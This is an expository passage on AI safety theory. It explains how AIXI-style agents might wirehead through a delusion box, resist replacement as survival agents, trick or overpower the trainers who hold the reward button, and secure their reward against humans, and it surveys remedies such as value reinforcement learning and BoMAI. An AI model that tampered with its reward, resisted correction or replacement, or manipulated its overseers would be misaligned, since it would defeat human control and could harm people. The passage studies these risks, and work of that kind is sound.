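The agent chooses the function. Each of its actions consists of a program for the box and an ordinary action for the inner environment, which has no access to the program. At first the box passes every percept on unchanged. The *inner reward* is the reward before it enters the box. If the agent programs the box to overwrite every reward with 1, it receives the maximum in every cycle, whatever the inner reward is.

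The box stands for any way an agent might control its own input, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) treats it as a formal version of *wireheading*. The term comes from 1950s experiments in which rats neglected eating in order to activate a wire connected to their brains' pleasure centres.

AIXI needs no new equation to deal with the box, because the inner environment and the box together form one computable environment. The agent doesn't initially know that its actions have two parts, so it has to learn this from its percepts.

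### When AIXI prefers the box

Let $P$ be the probability that the agent gives to the existence of the box, and $r$ the average reward per step that it expects if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Hibbard restates Ring and Orseau's comparison as two bounds on the average reward per step:

$$V_{\text{use}}\;\geq\;P\qquad\qquad V_{\text{leave}}\;\leq\;rP+(1-P)$$

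Setting the box to 1 earns 1 if the box exists and at least 0 if it does not. Leaving it alone earns $r$ if the box exists and at most 1 if it does not. The agent must therefore prefer the box once $P > rP + (1-P)$, which Ring and Orseau rearrange to

$$P>\frac{1}{2-r}$$

For $r = 0.8$ the threshold is $1/1.2$, or about 0.83. It is about 0.67 for an agent that earns 0.5 per step without the box, and about 0.99 for one that earns 0.99. Higher ordinary rewards therefore delay the switch, but only perfect rewards prevent it.

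Hibbard notes that the inequality holds for any prior, not just the universal mixture, and also for an agent that replaces the mixture with the single most probable model of its world. Ring and Orseau add that a *Gödel machine*, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove the change worthwhile, would not avoid the box either.

One objection is that the agent may never learn that the box exists. Ring and Orseau assume in a footnote that the agent has already explored and that its estimate $P$ is as high as the argument requires. Exploration can bring $P$ arbitrarily close to 1, as Hibbard writes, but AIXI explores only where it expects exploration to increase its reward, so its definition doesn't guarantee that $P$ will get that high.

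It often does pay, at values of $P$ far below the threshold. The two bounds assume the worst about using the box and the best about leaving it alone. Suppose instead that the agent can try the box for one step, loses only that step's reward if there is no box, and then goes back to earning $r$. With $n$ steps left, the trial is worth making if

$$\frac{P}{1-P}>\frac{r}{n(1-r)}$$

For $r = 0.8$, the right-hand side is $4/n$. The agent tries the box if $P$ is above 29% with ten steps left, 3.8% with a hundred, and 0.4% with a thousand. It used the same calculation when it chose to try lever A.

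This argument requires that a failed attempt lose the agent little reward. If the agent expects to lose all future reward after a failed attempt, it needs $P > 0.8$ however long it runs. A dogmatic prior under which every attempt to program the box leads to "hell" would keep AIXI from ever trying. The inequality is sound, but whether AIXI will come to satisfy it depends on its prior and on how much reward it would lose by finding out.

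In AIXItl's vote, a program that uses the box might have an advantage over one that works at a difficult task, because a constant reward of 1 is easier to add up than the uncertain results of a long plan. But the program using the box can claim that reward only for environments in which it can establish, within $t$ steps, that the box works. Ring and Orseau's proofs do not cover this bounded case.

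### Three other agents with the same box

Ring and Orseau compare AIXI's kind of agent with three others that learn and plan in the same way but maximise something else.

| Agent | What it maximises | How it weighs the future | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking (includes AIXI) | The reward it receives | The next $m$ steps equally | Yes, to overwrite the reward |
| Goal-seeking | One success, which its observations must show | Half as much with each step of delay | Yes, to fake the observations |
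| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next percept | The next $m$ steps equally | Yes, to make its percepts predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | The total weight of the environments it can rule out | Only the moment $m$ steps ahead | Not consistently |

The goal-seeking agent values success more the sooner it comes, so a quick fake success can be worth more to it than a slow real one. Suppose the real goal takes 20 steps, while 5 observations faked by the box would satisfy the agent's definition of success. The real route is worth at most $2^{-20}$ and the fake one at least $P\cdot 2^{-5}$, so the agent uses the box once $P$ exceeds $2^{-15}$, or about 0.00003.

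For the prediction-seeking agent, Ring and Orseau use the fact that a universal predictor makes roughly $-\log_2\rho(q)$ errors before it learns an environment $q$ with prior weight $\rho(q)$. If all environments with a box have a combined weight of $2^{-20}$ and the true one has a weight of $2^{-1000}$, the agent needs about 20 errors to become convinced that the box exists and about 1,000 to learn everything else. It therefore finds the box first, and can then avoid all further errors by having the box print endless zeros.

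Percepts that the knowledge-seeking agent wrote itself can confirm that a box exists, but the agent cannot use them to learn which of the many worlds with a box is the real one. To learn that, it has to let the inner percepts through. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) adds the condition that the box must be unable to produce random noise, since this agent values percepts that it cannot predict.

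Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and support them with "arguments", which Hibbard points out are not complete proofs despite their formal notation. The algebra for the reward-seeking and goal-seeking agents is rigorous if we assume a value of $P$. The argument about the knowledge-seeking agent covers only a version that already knows its environment. Ring and Orseau expect the learning version to behave similarly but do not prove it.

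The agents also differ in how much of the world they can still observe. A reward-seeker can overwrite the reward and leave the observation alone, so it keeps an accurate view of the world while its reward stays at 1. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker must overwrite the observations themselves, so they lose that view. Ring and Orseau compare the reward-seeker's use of the box to human drug use, except that the agent does not lose its ability to reason. It can still plan to protect its source of reward.

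### When the environment can rewrite the agent

An agent behind a Cartesian boundary loses nothing by using the delusion box, because nothing can stop it from choosing its next action. Ring and Orseau remove this protection in the second half of their paper. They store the agent's program in the inner environment, where other things can read and change it, and an infinitely fast device outside the environment executes it. The agent's action now has a third part, a proposed next version of its program. The environment's output includes the program that will run next, which may be the proposed one, the old one or a different one.

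Ring and Orseau replace the maximum over each later action in AIXI's planning equation with the action that the program running at that point would take. This lets the agent foresee what a damaged version of itself would do.

They then define a *survival agent*, whose utility is 1 in each step in which its original program is still intact and 0 otherwise. They argue that a reward-seeker with a delusion box is equivalent to this agent under two conditions:

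- The only program that can replace the agent is a "simpleton", which always takes the same action and makes the box output a reward of 0.
- The agent still receives full information about the inner environment alongside the altered reward.

As long as the original program is running, it sets the box to 1 and receives a reward of 1. If the simpleton is running, the reward is 0. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the program is intact, so the two agents have the same utility function. They also have the same horizon, so the same policy is best for both.

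The argument is valid for this special case and for agents that already know their environment. Ring and Orseau conclude more broadly that real reward-seekers with access to a box can behave like survival agents "under reasonable circumstances", and consider it reasonable that learning agents would do the same in the limit. However, if the replacement program also kept the box at 1, the original agent would expect the same reward either way and so have no reason to resist replacement. The agent protects its stream of rewards, and its program matters to it only because the rewards depend on that program.

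The agents that blind themselves need information to avoid danger, but they have to stop using the box to get it. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeker might first look for a safe state, by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and then start using the box. The reward-seeker can use the box and get this information at the same time. The knowledge-seeker also has to preserve its program, but it does not become a survival agent, because staying intact does not ensure that it learns anything.

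AIXI itself cannot reason this way about its own program. *The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue between a critic, Rob B, and a fictional defender, Xia, argues that AIXI can learn in great detail what its hardware looks like and still never consider that damage to that hardware could corrupt its memories. It might smash its own camera, believing it would see better without a dirty lens. Xia suggests training AIXI with small punishments as it approaches danger. Rob B replies that this would teach AIXI what its programmers consider dangerous, but that it might still jump off a cliff to test whether there is a large reward at the bottom.

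This limits what we can conclude from the survival result, but it does not protect the trainers, who are part of the environment that AIXI models.

### The people who hold the button

In Hutter's original setup, a human watches the agent and presses a reward button when it does well. *The Problem with AIXI* describes what AIXI would learn under this arrangement. AIXI notices that the trainer's hand moves towards the punishment button just before each punishment, suspects that it won't be punished when the hand is absent, and tests this at the first opportunity. With enough data, it also learns about the people who control the buttons. According to Rob B, it eventually realises that the best policy is to seize the reward button and neutralise anyone who might interfere.

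Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe the wider problem as one of *robust delegation*, in which someone hands a task to a much more intelligent agent. They ask how such an agent could reliably learn or respect the goals of someone it can manipulate. Nothing in AIXI's definition requires it to respect its trainer's goals. The agent receives the same $r_k$ whether the trainer presses the button because the work is good or because the agent has tricked them. Demski and Garrabrant also note that an agent inside its world has no well-defined input and output channels, so a real machine would have many more places to interfere with than the one line on Hutter's diagram.

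Seizing a button can be costly, and the equation takes the cost into account. Suppose the trainer's rewards average $r$ per step and $n$ steps remain. An attempt on the button takes $c$ steps without reward and succeeds with probability $s$. Success brings 1 per step from then on, and failure brings 0, because the trainers shut everything down. The attempt is worth $s(n-c)$ and good behaviour is worth $rn$. For $r = 0.8$ and $c = 50$:

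- With 100 steps left, even certain success earns only 50, against 80 for good behaviour.
- With 1,000 steps left, the agent needs a chance of success above 84%.
- With a million steps left, it needs just over 80%.

A longer horizon makes the delay unimportant, but the risk of failure remains. The chance of success must always exceed $r$, so a trainer who gives an average reward of 0.99 deters any agent that is less than 99% sure of success. This works against a weak agent, but an agent that can make itself almost certain of success can wait until it is, because AIXI's plans can be conditional. One such plan is to behave well until the chance of success exceeds 99%.

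### The box and the camera

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne published the most detailed version of this argument in 2022, in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*. In *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article in The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter explain it with a magic box (unrelated to the delusion box) that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the display, and the agent receives the number as its reward. The example deliberately leaves out the problem of measuring the right thing.

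The reward could equal the number on the box (the *distal* hypothesis) or the number the camera records (the *proximal* hypothesis). An agent that believed the distal hypothesis would try to improve the world. The two numbers have always been the same, so both hypotheses fit all past rewards equally well, and one might object that the agent therefore has no reason to favour tampering.

The reply is that the agent can experiment by writing a 1 on a piece of paper and holding it between the box and the camera. It then receives a reward of 1, whatever the box displays. Every program $q$ that printed the number on the box has now failed to reproduce a past reward, so AIXI drops it, as it dropped program X in the toy case. The remaining programs predict that the camera's view determines the reward, and AIXI plans accordingly.

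If the agent only taped the paper in place and left everyone alone, people would notice and switch it off, Cohen says in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. That plan yields little reward in the long run, so the agent also has to secure its reward. He adds that it would always prefer to raise the probability of maximum reward for the next million years from $1-10^{-6}$ to $1-10^{-7}$, perhaps by building a defence against comets. Humans would count the energy used as a drawback, but AIXI's equation has no term for it. Cohen and Hutter conclude that people would end up competing with the agent for every joule of usable energy.

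When two plans both earn almost the maximum reward, they differ only in their remaining risk, and AIXI picks the one with the lower risk, however small the difference. It may still reject a safety measure that brings a risk of its own. Cohen says that an agent whose rewards are already nearly certain has reason to avoid things nobody has done before, such as taking apart the computer it runs on.

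### Six assumptions

In Hear This Idea's interview, Cohen lists the assumptions behind the paper:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a human.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It does not start with an overwhelming bias against the proximal hypothesis.
4. It can test the hypotheses at little cost.
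5. Its actions are rich enough that some plan would secure its reward against human interference.
6. It would beat a less capable opponent at any game that it can win.

AIXI satisfies the assumptions about hypotheses and rational planning by definition, since it considers every computable hypothesis and counts the future benefit of learning. AIXItl satisfies them only as far as its programs can justify the resulting plans. Cohen says he has designed an agent that violates the rational planning assumption. He also describes a pessimistic agent that judges each plan by the worst prediction among its plausible models and asks a human mentor to act when every plan looks bad.

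How strongly AIXI is biased against the proximal hypothesis depends on program length. If the shortest proximal program is $b$ bits longer than the shortest distal one, its relative weight is about $2^{-b}$, and no amount of ordinary experience changes this ratio. The earlier condition for a one-step trial, with $r = 0.8$, then becomes $n > 2^{b+2}$. Each additional bit doubles the number of steps the agent must have left for the experiment to be worth a step's reward. At 10 bits it needs more than 4,096 steps, and at 30 bits more than $2^{32}$, which is the whole lifetime Hutter imagined for his agent.

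A bias of thirty bits is very small, and Cohen agrees that it would exist for an agent that only plays chess, because "I get reward when I win" is a far shorter hypothesis than one that includes planet Earth and a computer that evaluates the game. But an agent that works in the physical world already needs a model of cameras and computers to do its job. Adding to that model that the reward is what the camera sees may take only a few extra bits. Nobody has calculated $b$ for any realistic case, and the result would depend on the choice of universal machine.

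One interviewer proposes teaching the agent the difference by holding up the paper during training and marking those rewards as false. Cohen replies that a slightly longer proximal hypothesis still fits, namely that the reward is what the camera sees except when somebody presses the "false" button. The training adds a few bits to $b$ without ruling out proximal hypotheses. He thinks researchers should examine whether many such additions could make the proximal hypothesis too complex to be worth testing.

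How much an agent loses by running a test depends above all on its horizon. Cohen accepts that an agent that counts only the next few rewards has little reason to experiment, and he finds it hard to imagine an agent that could take over the world within an hour. But if such an agent could break the clock that ends its hour, the relevant time would be how long it takes to break the clock. In AIXI's equation, the last cycle $m$ is a fixed number that nothing in the environment can change, but in a real machine it would be enforced by a physical part, which could be changed like any other.

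Another doubt is whether training by reward produces agents that pursue reward, since evolution selected humans for reproduction but few people try to have as many children as possible. Cohen answers that evolution is a slow and crude optimiser. He also argues that an agent that must work out what counts as success in each new task has to learn this from something it observes, and that it can interfere with whatever it observes. The doubt matters for trained systems but not for AIXI, which maximises reward by definition.

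The assumption that the agent would win has the least support. Cohen calls it "pretty clear", and the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* makes the conclusion about competition for energy conditional on assumptions. No theorem proves it for AIXI, and being optimal on average does not imply that AIXI would win any particular contest. *The Problem with AIXI* gives a reason to expect failure, which is that an agent that cannot understand changes to its own program would be poor at improving itself. Rob B doubts that such an agent is a plausible candidate for a dangerous AI. Cohen doubts that the argument applies to agents too weak to take over, because people would switch them off at the first sign of trouble.

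Designers can try to make the remaining assumption false by leaving the agent no available plan that would secure the reward. Cohen describes a sealed room that contains the agent's screen and a human operator who gives the rewards. The agent can only display text, and it counts only the rewards it receives before the door opens, so it gains nothing from what it might cause outside after that. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter present a variant of AIXI that they call "unambitious". They show that, given a formal assumption about its world-model, it eventually learns that intervening in the outside world has no effect on its reward. The agent can still influence the operator, and Cohen concedes that it might manipulate that person into rewarding false answers.

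## Agents built to treat reward as evidence

AIXI's equation uses each reward both as data that eliminates environment programs and as a number to add up. An agent that treated reward only as information would still use it to eliminate programs but would maximise something else. Theorists have designed several such agents on paper, along with one that still maximises reward but has little to gain from interfering with the outside world.

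### Two states and two readings of a signal

Suppose an agent can move to one of two states, where it will receive a signal of 1 or 0. The *true utility* of a state is how good it is by the designer's standards. In state 1, the true utility is 1 or 0 with equal odds, and the signal matches it. In state 2, the true utility is 0, but the signal is always 1. The agent knows all of this.

A reward-seeker such as AIXI compares expected signals, which are 0.5 in state 1 and 1 in state 2, so it picks state 2. An agent that reads the signal as evidence picks state 1 because it compares expected utilities, which are 0.5 in state 1 and 0 in state 2.

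The two agents agree about every fact. The reward-seeker knows that the signal in state 2 is worthless as evidence of utility and goes there anyway, so better information would not change its choice. Unlike the reward-seeker, the evidence-reader needs a notion of utility separate from the signal, and beliefs about how the signal depends on utility in each state.

### Knowledge-seeking agents

The most radical change is to remove reward from the agent's goal. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), Orseau proposed an agent that needs no teacher and whose only goal is to explore its world as well as possible, so it treats a reward as just another observation.

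In the simplest version, which Hibbard writes as $u(h)=-\rho(h)$, the utility of a history $h$ is minus the total prior weight of the programs that would have produced it. The more programs the agent rules out, the higher its utility. Later versions measure progress in bits. An *entropy-seeking* agent maximises the expected value of $-\log_2\xi(e\mid h,a)$, so it values percepts that it considers improbable. An *information-seeking* agent maximises the expected change in its own beliefs. For a single step, its objective is

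$$\sum_{e}\xi(e\mid h,a)\sum_{\nu}w(\nu\mid h\,a\,e)\,\log_2\frac{w(\nu\mid h\,a\,e)}{w(\nu\mid h)}$$

where $w(\nu\mid h)$ is the weight of environment $\nu$ after history $h$.

Leike (2016) points out in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that the two objectives coincide if every environment under consideration is deterministic. They differ in a random world. Suppose a screen shows one of 256 patterns at random, and all the agent's hypotheses agree about this. Each pattern has a probability of 1/256, so the entropy-seeker counts 8 bits every time it looks at the screen. An experiment that decides between two equally likely theories counts for only 1 bit, and only once. The entropy-seeker therefore watches the screen. The information-seeker ignores it because the patterns don't change any of the weights, so the logarithm is zero.

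*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of universal agents, includes a grid world with a noise source next to the starting position, and entropy-seeking agents in that world stop exploring. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) shows that the information-seeking agent does not count noise as information.

Of the two states above, an information-seeker chooses state 1, because the signal there provides 1 bit of information and the signal in state 2 provides none. An agent that treats reward as evidence makes the same choice for a different reason. If the information-seeker were told in advance that state 1 has a utility of 1, it would learn nothing from either state, so it would be indifferent between them even though state 1 is good and state 2 is worthless.

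It also differs from AIXI in what it will give up for information. It would try an unknown lever even on its last step, and it would give up all future reward for the one bit it would learn from the lever, as long as it could keep learning without the reward.

Orseau and colleagues show that the agent learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take, whereas AIXI's prediction guarantee covers only the actions it takes. The agent also avoids inescapable traps. According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), both the entropy-seeking and the information-seeking agent eventually perform as well as possible, by their own measures, in every deterministic computable environment. AIXI has no such guarantee for reward.

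The drawback is that nobody can direct the agent to a task. The agent treats a trainer's reward as just another observation, and once it can predict that observation, it has nothing more to learn from it. It may learn everything about a floor and still have no reason to clean it. Its objective also contains nothing that would keep it from running a harmful experiment if the result would be informative.

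### Reward as evidence about an unknown goal

*Value learning*, which Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011, gives the agent a goal in the world without telling it what the goal is. As Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, describe it, the agent tries to optimise the state of its environment according to a true utility function $u^*$, which it has to learn from its observations. For an action $a$, a resulting state $s$ and an observation $o$, one can write the objective as

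$$V(a)=\sum_{s,o}P(s,o\mid a)\sum_u P(u\mid s,o)\,u(s)$$

The designer must supply $P(u\mid s,o)$, a rule for what each observation implies about the goal. Everitt and Hutter find earlier proposals for this rule either vague or open to manipulation. Their own scheme, *value reinforcement learning*, uses the reward as the observation.

A single round works as follows:

1. The agent takes an action $a$, which leads to a state $s$.
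2. A *principal*, such as a chess referee, looks at the state and issues the *inner reward* $\check r=u^*(s)$.
3. A *self-delusion function* $d_s$ turns the inner reward into the reward that arrives, $r=d_s(\check r)$.
4. The agent receives $r$ and never sees $\check r$.

The function $d_s$ can alter the reward, just as the delusion box can alter a whole percept. It is part of the state, so the agent can change it through ordinary actions such as rewiring a sensor. If nobody has interfered, $d_s$ passes the inner reward on unchanged. If the sensor is stuck at 1, $d_s$ gives 1 for every inner reward.

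The agent has two sets of beliefs. The first, $B$, covers what will happen: $B(s\mid a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to state $s$, and $B(r\mid s)$ is the probability of receiving reward $r$ there. The second, $C$, covers what is good: $C(u)$ is the prior probability that $u$ is the true utility function, and $C(r\mid s)$ adds up the probabilities of all the functions that rate state $s$ at exactly $r$. With these, the value of an action is

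$$V(a)=\sum_s B(s\mid a)\sum_r B(r\mid s)\,\bar u(s,r)$$

where $\bar u(s,r)=\sum_u C(u\mid s,r)\,u(s)$ is the average of the utility functions' ratings of state $s$, weighted by their probabilities after a reward $r$.

On its own, this objective is equivalent to AIXI's kind of objective, which is to maximise expected reward. An agent can therefore learn a utility function from its rewards, maximise that function and still behave exactly like a reward-seeker. Since the agent cannot see the inner reward, it has to apply Bayes' rule to the received one. After a reward $r$ in state $s$, it keeps only the utility functions with $u(s)=r$. These all assign the state the value $r$, so their average is also $r$, and the formula reduces to the expected reward, $\sum_{s,r} B(s\mid a)B(r\mid s)\,r$. Everitt and Hutter prove this equivalence.

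### Flattering evidence

Everitt and Hutter use chess to show what goes wrong. The agent can reach a neutral position or a lost one, and it considers two utility functions:

| Utility function | Prior probability | Neutral position | Lost position |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_1$: losing is bad | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| $u_2$: losing is good | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the agent loses on purpose and fixes its reward sensor at 1. Only $u_2$ gives a lost position a utility of 1, so after this reward the agent is certain that $u_2$ is correct. Under $u_2$, the lost position is worth 1 and the neutral one is worth 0. The agent therefore chooses to lose, foreseeing that this will produce evidence for an easily satisfied goal.

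The same thing can happen with the two states from before if the agent is even slightly unsure about state 2. Suppose it assigns a 1% probability to a utility function that rates state 2 at 1 and state 1 at 0, and splits the rest evenly between the two original possibilities. The signal in state 2 is 1, which is consistent only with the 1% function. The unconstrained agent therefore values state 2 at 1 and state 1 at 0.495, so it goes to state 2.

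Everitt and Hutter prevent this with a constraint on actions. An action is *consistency preserving* if, for every state $s$ to which it might lead and every reward $r$,

$$B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s)$$

The constraint requires the rewards the agent expects to receive to match the rewards it thinks the state deserves. Losing at chess with the sensor fixed at 1 violates the constraint, since $B$ gives a reward of 1 a probability of 1 and $C$ gives it only 1/3. State 2 also violates it, with probabilities of 1 under $B$ and 0.01 under $C$. With these options ruled out, the chess agent compares a loss without the sensor fixed, worth $\tfrac23\cdot(-1)+\tfrac13\cdot 1=-\tfrac13$, with the neutral position, worth 0, and tries not to lose. The other agent goes to state 1.

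The proof that the constraint works takes one line. By Bayes' rule, $C(u\mid s,r)=C(u)\,C(r\mid s,u)/C(r\mid s)$. If $B(r\mid s)$ equals the denominator, the two cancel, and

$$\sum_r B(r\mid s)\,C(u\mid s,r)=\sum_r C(u)\,C(r\mid s,u)=C(u)$$

So the agent cannot expect its own action to shift its beliefs about the goal in any particular direction. The value of an action becomes $\sum_{s,u}B(s\mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s)$, which no longer contains the reward. The agent still learns, because the reward it receives changes its beliefs. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking into a fridge, where deciding to look shouldn't tell you whether there is milk inside, but seeing the milk should. Self-delusion would be like looking in while holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes.

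If the agent maximised that last expression directly, without a constraint, and $C(u)$ stayed fixed, the agent would never learn. If $C(u)$ changed after each reward, the agent would have a slightly different goal at each step, and its present self would have reason to stop its later selves from learning anything.

### What the constraint assumes

The main attraction of this constraint is that the designer does not have to list the actions that count as tampering. However, it requires $B$ and $C$ to agree in every state where the reward is honest. Everitt and Hutter sketch how to obtain such a $C$. The designer picks a few states in which the signal is certainly honest, reads off the rewards the agent expects there, and solves a system of linear equations for the probabilities of the utility functions. In their toy model, with seven possible rewards and ten utility functions, two well-chosen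 states were enough.

The model has 20 states, which combine five inner states with four sensor conditions: honest, inverted, stuck at −3 and stuck at 3. The reward-seeker always picked a state with the sensor stuck at 3. The constrained agent recovered $C$ to high precision, and under most settings the constraint left it only states with an honest sensor. These results confirm little beyond the algebra in a world where the agent can choose its state directly.

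Some tampering passes the test. In the neutral chess position, where both utility functions give 0, a sensor stuck at 0 makes no difference to $B$ or $C$. Everitt and Hutter write that it also passes in the lost position, but there the probability of a reward of 0 is 1 under $B$ and 0 under $C$, so it fails by their definition. They assume that sensors are accurate unless the agent deliberately interferes. The constraint removes the agent's reason to interfere, but other people might still do so.

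A harder problem is that a utility function can itself assign high utility to tampering. One such function rates each state by the reward the agent receives there, $u(s)=d_s(u'(s))$, where $u'$ produces the inner reward. It fits every reward the agent could ever receive, so no evidence can count against it. Everitt and Hutter suggest admitting only functions that don't depend on the state of the sensor, or hoping that the bad ones have too little prior weight to matter.

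The constraint must also hold in every state that the action might bring about. A universal mixture gives some positive probability to almost anything, including a broken sensor after a harmless action, so an agent with AIXI's beliefs might have no permitted action. Everitt and Hutter assume that at least one permitted action exists, and ask whether the constraint could hold on average instead. Their theorem covers a single action followed by a single reward. They leave open the extension to many steps, and whether two universal priors, one over environments and one over utility functions, could be consistent enough.

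### Utilities over a model of the world

If the designer already knows the goal, the agent doesn't have to infer it from rewards. Hibbard proposes computing utility from the agent's model of the world instead of from its observations. For example, he can't see his dogs, but he is confident that they are resting in the kitchen, and he judges their happiness by that belief rather than by anything he sees or hears. Watching a film on television changes what he sees but not what he believes about the dogs.

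His agent first finds the single program that best explains its history, $q_0=\arg\max_q P(h\mid q)\,\rho(q)$. It then averages over the possible histories $z$ of that program's internal states:

$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q_0)\;u_{q_0}(h,z)$$

In Hibbard's first example, the world consists of three on-off variables that follow a fixed pattern, except that one of them goes against the pattern with 1% probability at each step. The agent sees two of the variables and receives a utility of 1 whenever it correctly guesses the third. It can also overwrite its observations, but it doesn't, because it would then miss the random changes and guess less accurately.

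Hibbard's general reason why such agents don't delude themselves is that they need accurate estimates to get high utility. But this reason depends on his choice of a guessing game. He also mentions the utility function "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise". For that agent, expected utility is the probability that Smith is healthy, and an accurate estimate is useful only if it helps the agent choose what to do. The agent still gains nothing by faking a healthy Smith, because its model includes the fact that it faked the observation, but it doesn't always have a reason to observe him. Hibbard notes that in a deterministic world the agent would have no more use for observations once it had learned the model. He demonstrates his claims by example and doesn't prove them for a broad class of agents.

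The designer must describe the goal before the agent has a model, in terms that will later match something in that model. In the guessing game, the description is "the environment variable that is not observed" in either of the two observation variables. For Smith, it might include a name, an address and some photographs. If the match fails, the agent has no goal to pursue. Hibbard concedes that the approach is impossible if the designer knows nothing about the environment. Everitt and Hutter add that the utility function must read the agent's internal representation, which may be opaque even to the people who built it. They compare the choice of design to the choice of whether to enter Robert Nozick's experience machine, which offers the most pleasant delusions but makes its user useless to the real world. A reward-seeker would enter it, unlike a utility agent.

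### Why percepts are not enough

In 2012 Alex Mennen carried the idea over to AIXI itself, in the blog post *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*. His starting point is that a program and the agent's actions together determine everything that happens, seen or unseen. He therefore moves the sum of rewards inside the sum over programs and replaces it with a utility $u(q,a_1\ldots a_m)$:

$$a_k^{*}=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\;\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,e_1\ldots e_m}2^{-\ell(q)}\,u(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)$$

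An earlier proposal, by a blogger called Anja, used a utility function that scored the whole sequence of actions and observations. Mennen objects that an agent with such a utility function can still be deceived, because the score depends only on what the agent can observe. Suppose one program simulates a clean floor and another simulates a dirty floor with a photograph of a clean one in front of the camera. If both programs output the same percepts in response to the same actions, any function of that sequence must give them the same score, but a utility function over programs can give the first 1 and the second 0.

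A utility over histories can still give some protection against tampering, because the history includes the agent's actions. A designer who knew that the signal in state 2 was stuck could assign 0 to any history in which the agent moved there. But the designer would have to foresee every form of tampering, because the agent would exploit any that the designer missed.

Mennen writes that his version carries no danger of wireheading, and that all $u$ has to do is compute what happens in a given program and decide how desirable it is. This is difficult because the mixture contains every computable world, and $u$ would have to recognise a clean floor in each of them, whatever the program's physics and however it stores its data. Mennen's post does not construct such a function. The agent also cannot distinguish by experiment between two programs that always print the same percepts, so its estimate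 of the hidden facts depends on which program is shorter.

With an unlimited lifetime, Mennen also requires $u$ to be bounded and *continuous*, where continuous means that two action sequences that agree for long enough must have nearly equal utilities. AIXI's discounted rewards satisfy this condition automatically. It rules out cases like the following. Suppose an agent can press button $b$ once, for a utility of $1-1/n$ if it does so at step $n$ and 0 if it never does. Pressing later always yields more, so the agent waits forever and gets 0, like Hutter's agent that never takes its holiday.

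### General utilities and missing percepts

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, put utilities of this kind on a rigorous footing. They are motivated in part by the argument that AIXI would seek power whatever rewards its creators gave it. Their agent maximises

$$V^{\pi}=\int u\,dP_{\xi^{\pi}}$$

where $P_{\xi^\pi}$ is the probability distribution over histories that results from policy $\pi$ and the universal mixture. The utility $u$ can be any continuous, non-negative function of the history, with or without rewards in it. Wyeth and Hutter prove that a best policy then exists. Knowledge-seeking agents are a special case. Since $u$ depends on the history and not on the program behind it, Mennen's objection still applies.

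Without a sum of rewards, the designer has to decide what a history is worth if it breaks off. Some programs in the mixture stop printing percepts at some point, and no algorithm can filter them all out in advance. The probabilities of the next percept therefore add up to less than 1. The missing probability can be read as the agent's chance of death, in which case $u$ needs a value for every unfinished history. Wyeth and Hutter consider ignorance about what comes next an equally natural reading. Under that reading, they use a *Choquet integral*, which values an unfinished history by its worst possible continuation.

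Their example of a "perilous" environment shows that the choice can matter. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives 2, but each time it has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. Rewards are weighted by 1/2 in the first step, 1/4 in the second, and so on. Always taking action 1 has a value of 1. If the ending is treated as death, always taking action 2 has a value of only 2/3. On the ignorance reading, the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 per step, because this environment has no lower reward. That adds another 2/3, which raises the value of always taking action 2 to 4/3 and makes it the better choice.

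The two readings agree if rewards are non-negative and can be 0, as in Hutter's original setup, because the worst continuation is then zero reward forever. AIXI's sum of rewards had settled the matter implicitly.

The ignorance reading has an advantage for AIXItl, whose candidate programs must prove lower bounds on their own value. Wyeth and Hutter show that if a computer can approximate $u$ from below, it can also approximate the Choquet value from below. This property can fail on the death reading. They say the property can help to show that AIXItl converges, depending on the strength of its proof system. A version of AIXItl with a goal other than reward therefore seems possible in principle, though they do not construct one.

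### Keeping reward but limiting its reach

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, leave reward as the goal. Their agent, BoMAI (for "boxed myopic artificial intelligence"), works in episodes of $m$ steps in the sealed room described earlier. At step $j$ of episode $i$, it maximises

$$V^{\pi}_{\hat\nu}(h)=\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\hat\nu}\Big[\sum_{j'=j}^{m-1} r_{(i,j')}\;\Big|\;h\Big]$$

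where $\hat\nu$ is its most probable world-model at the start of the episode. Rewards from later episodes do not appear in the sum. If somebody opens the door early, the agent receives 0 for every remaining step.

BoMAI does not treat reward as evidence about anything else. Like AIXI, it would go to state 2 if it could get there from inside the room, for instance by tricking the operator, but it would have no reason to go if the only way there led through the outside world. The operator still has to judge whether the rewards inside the room are deserved.

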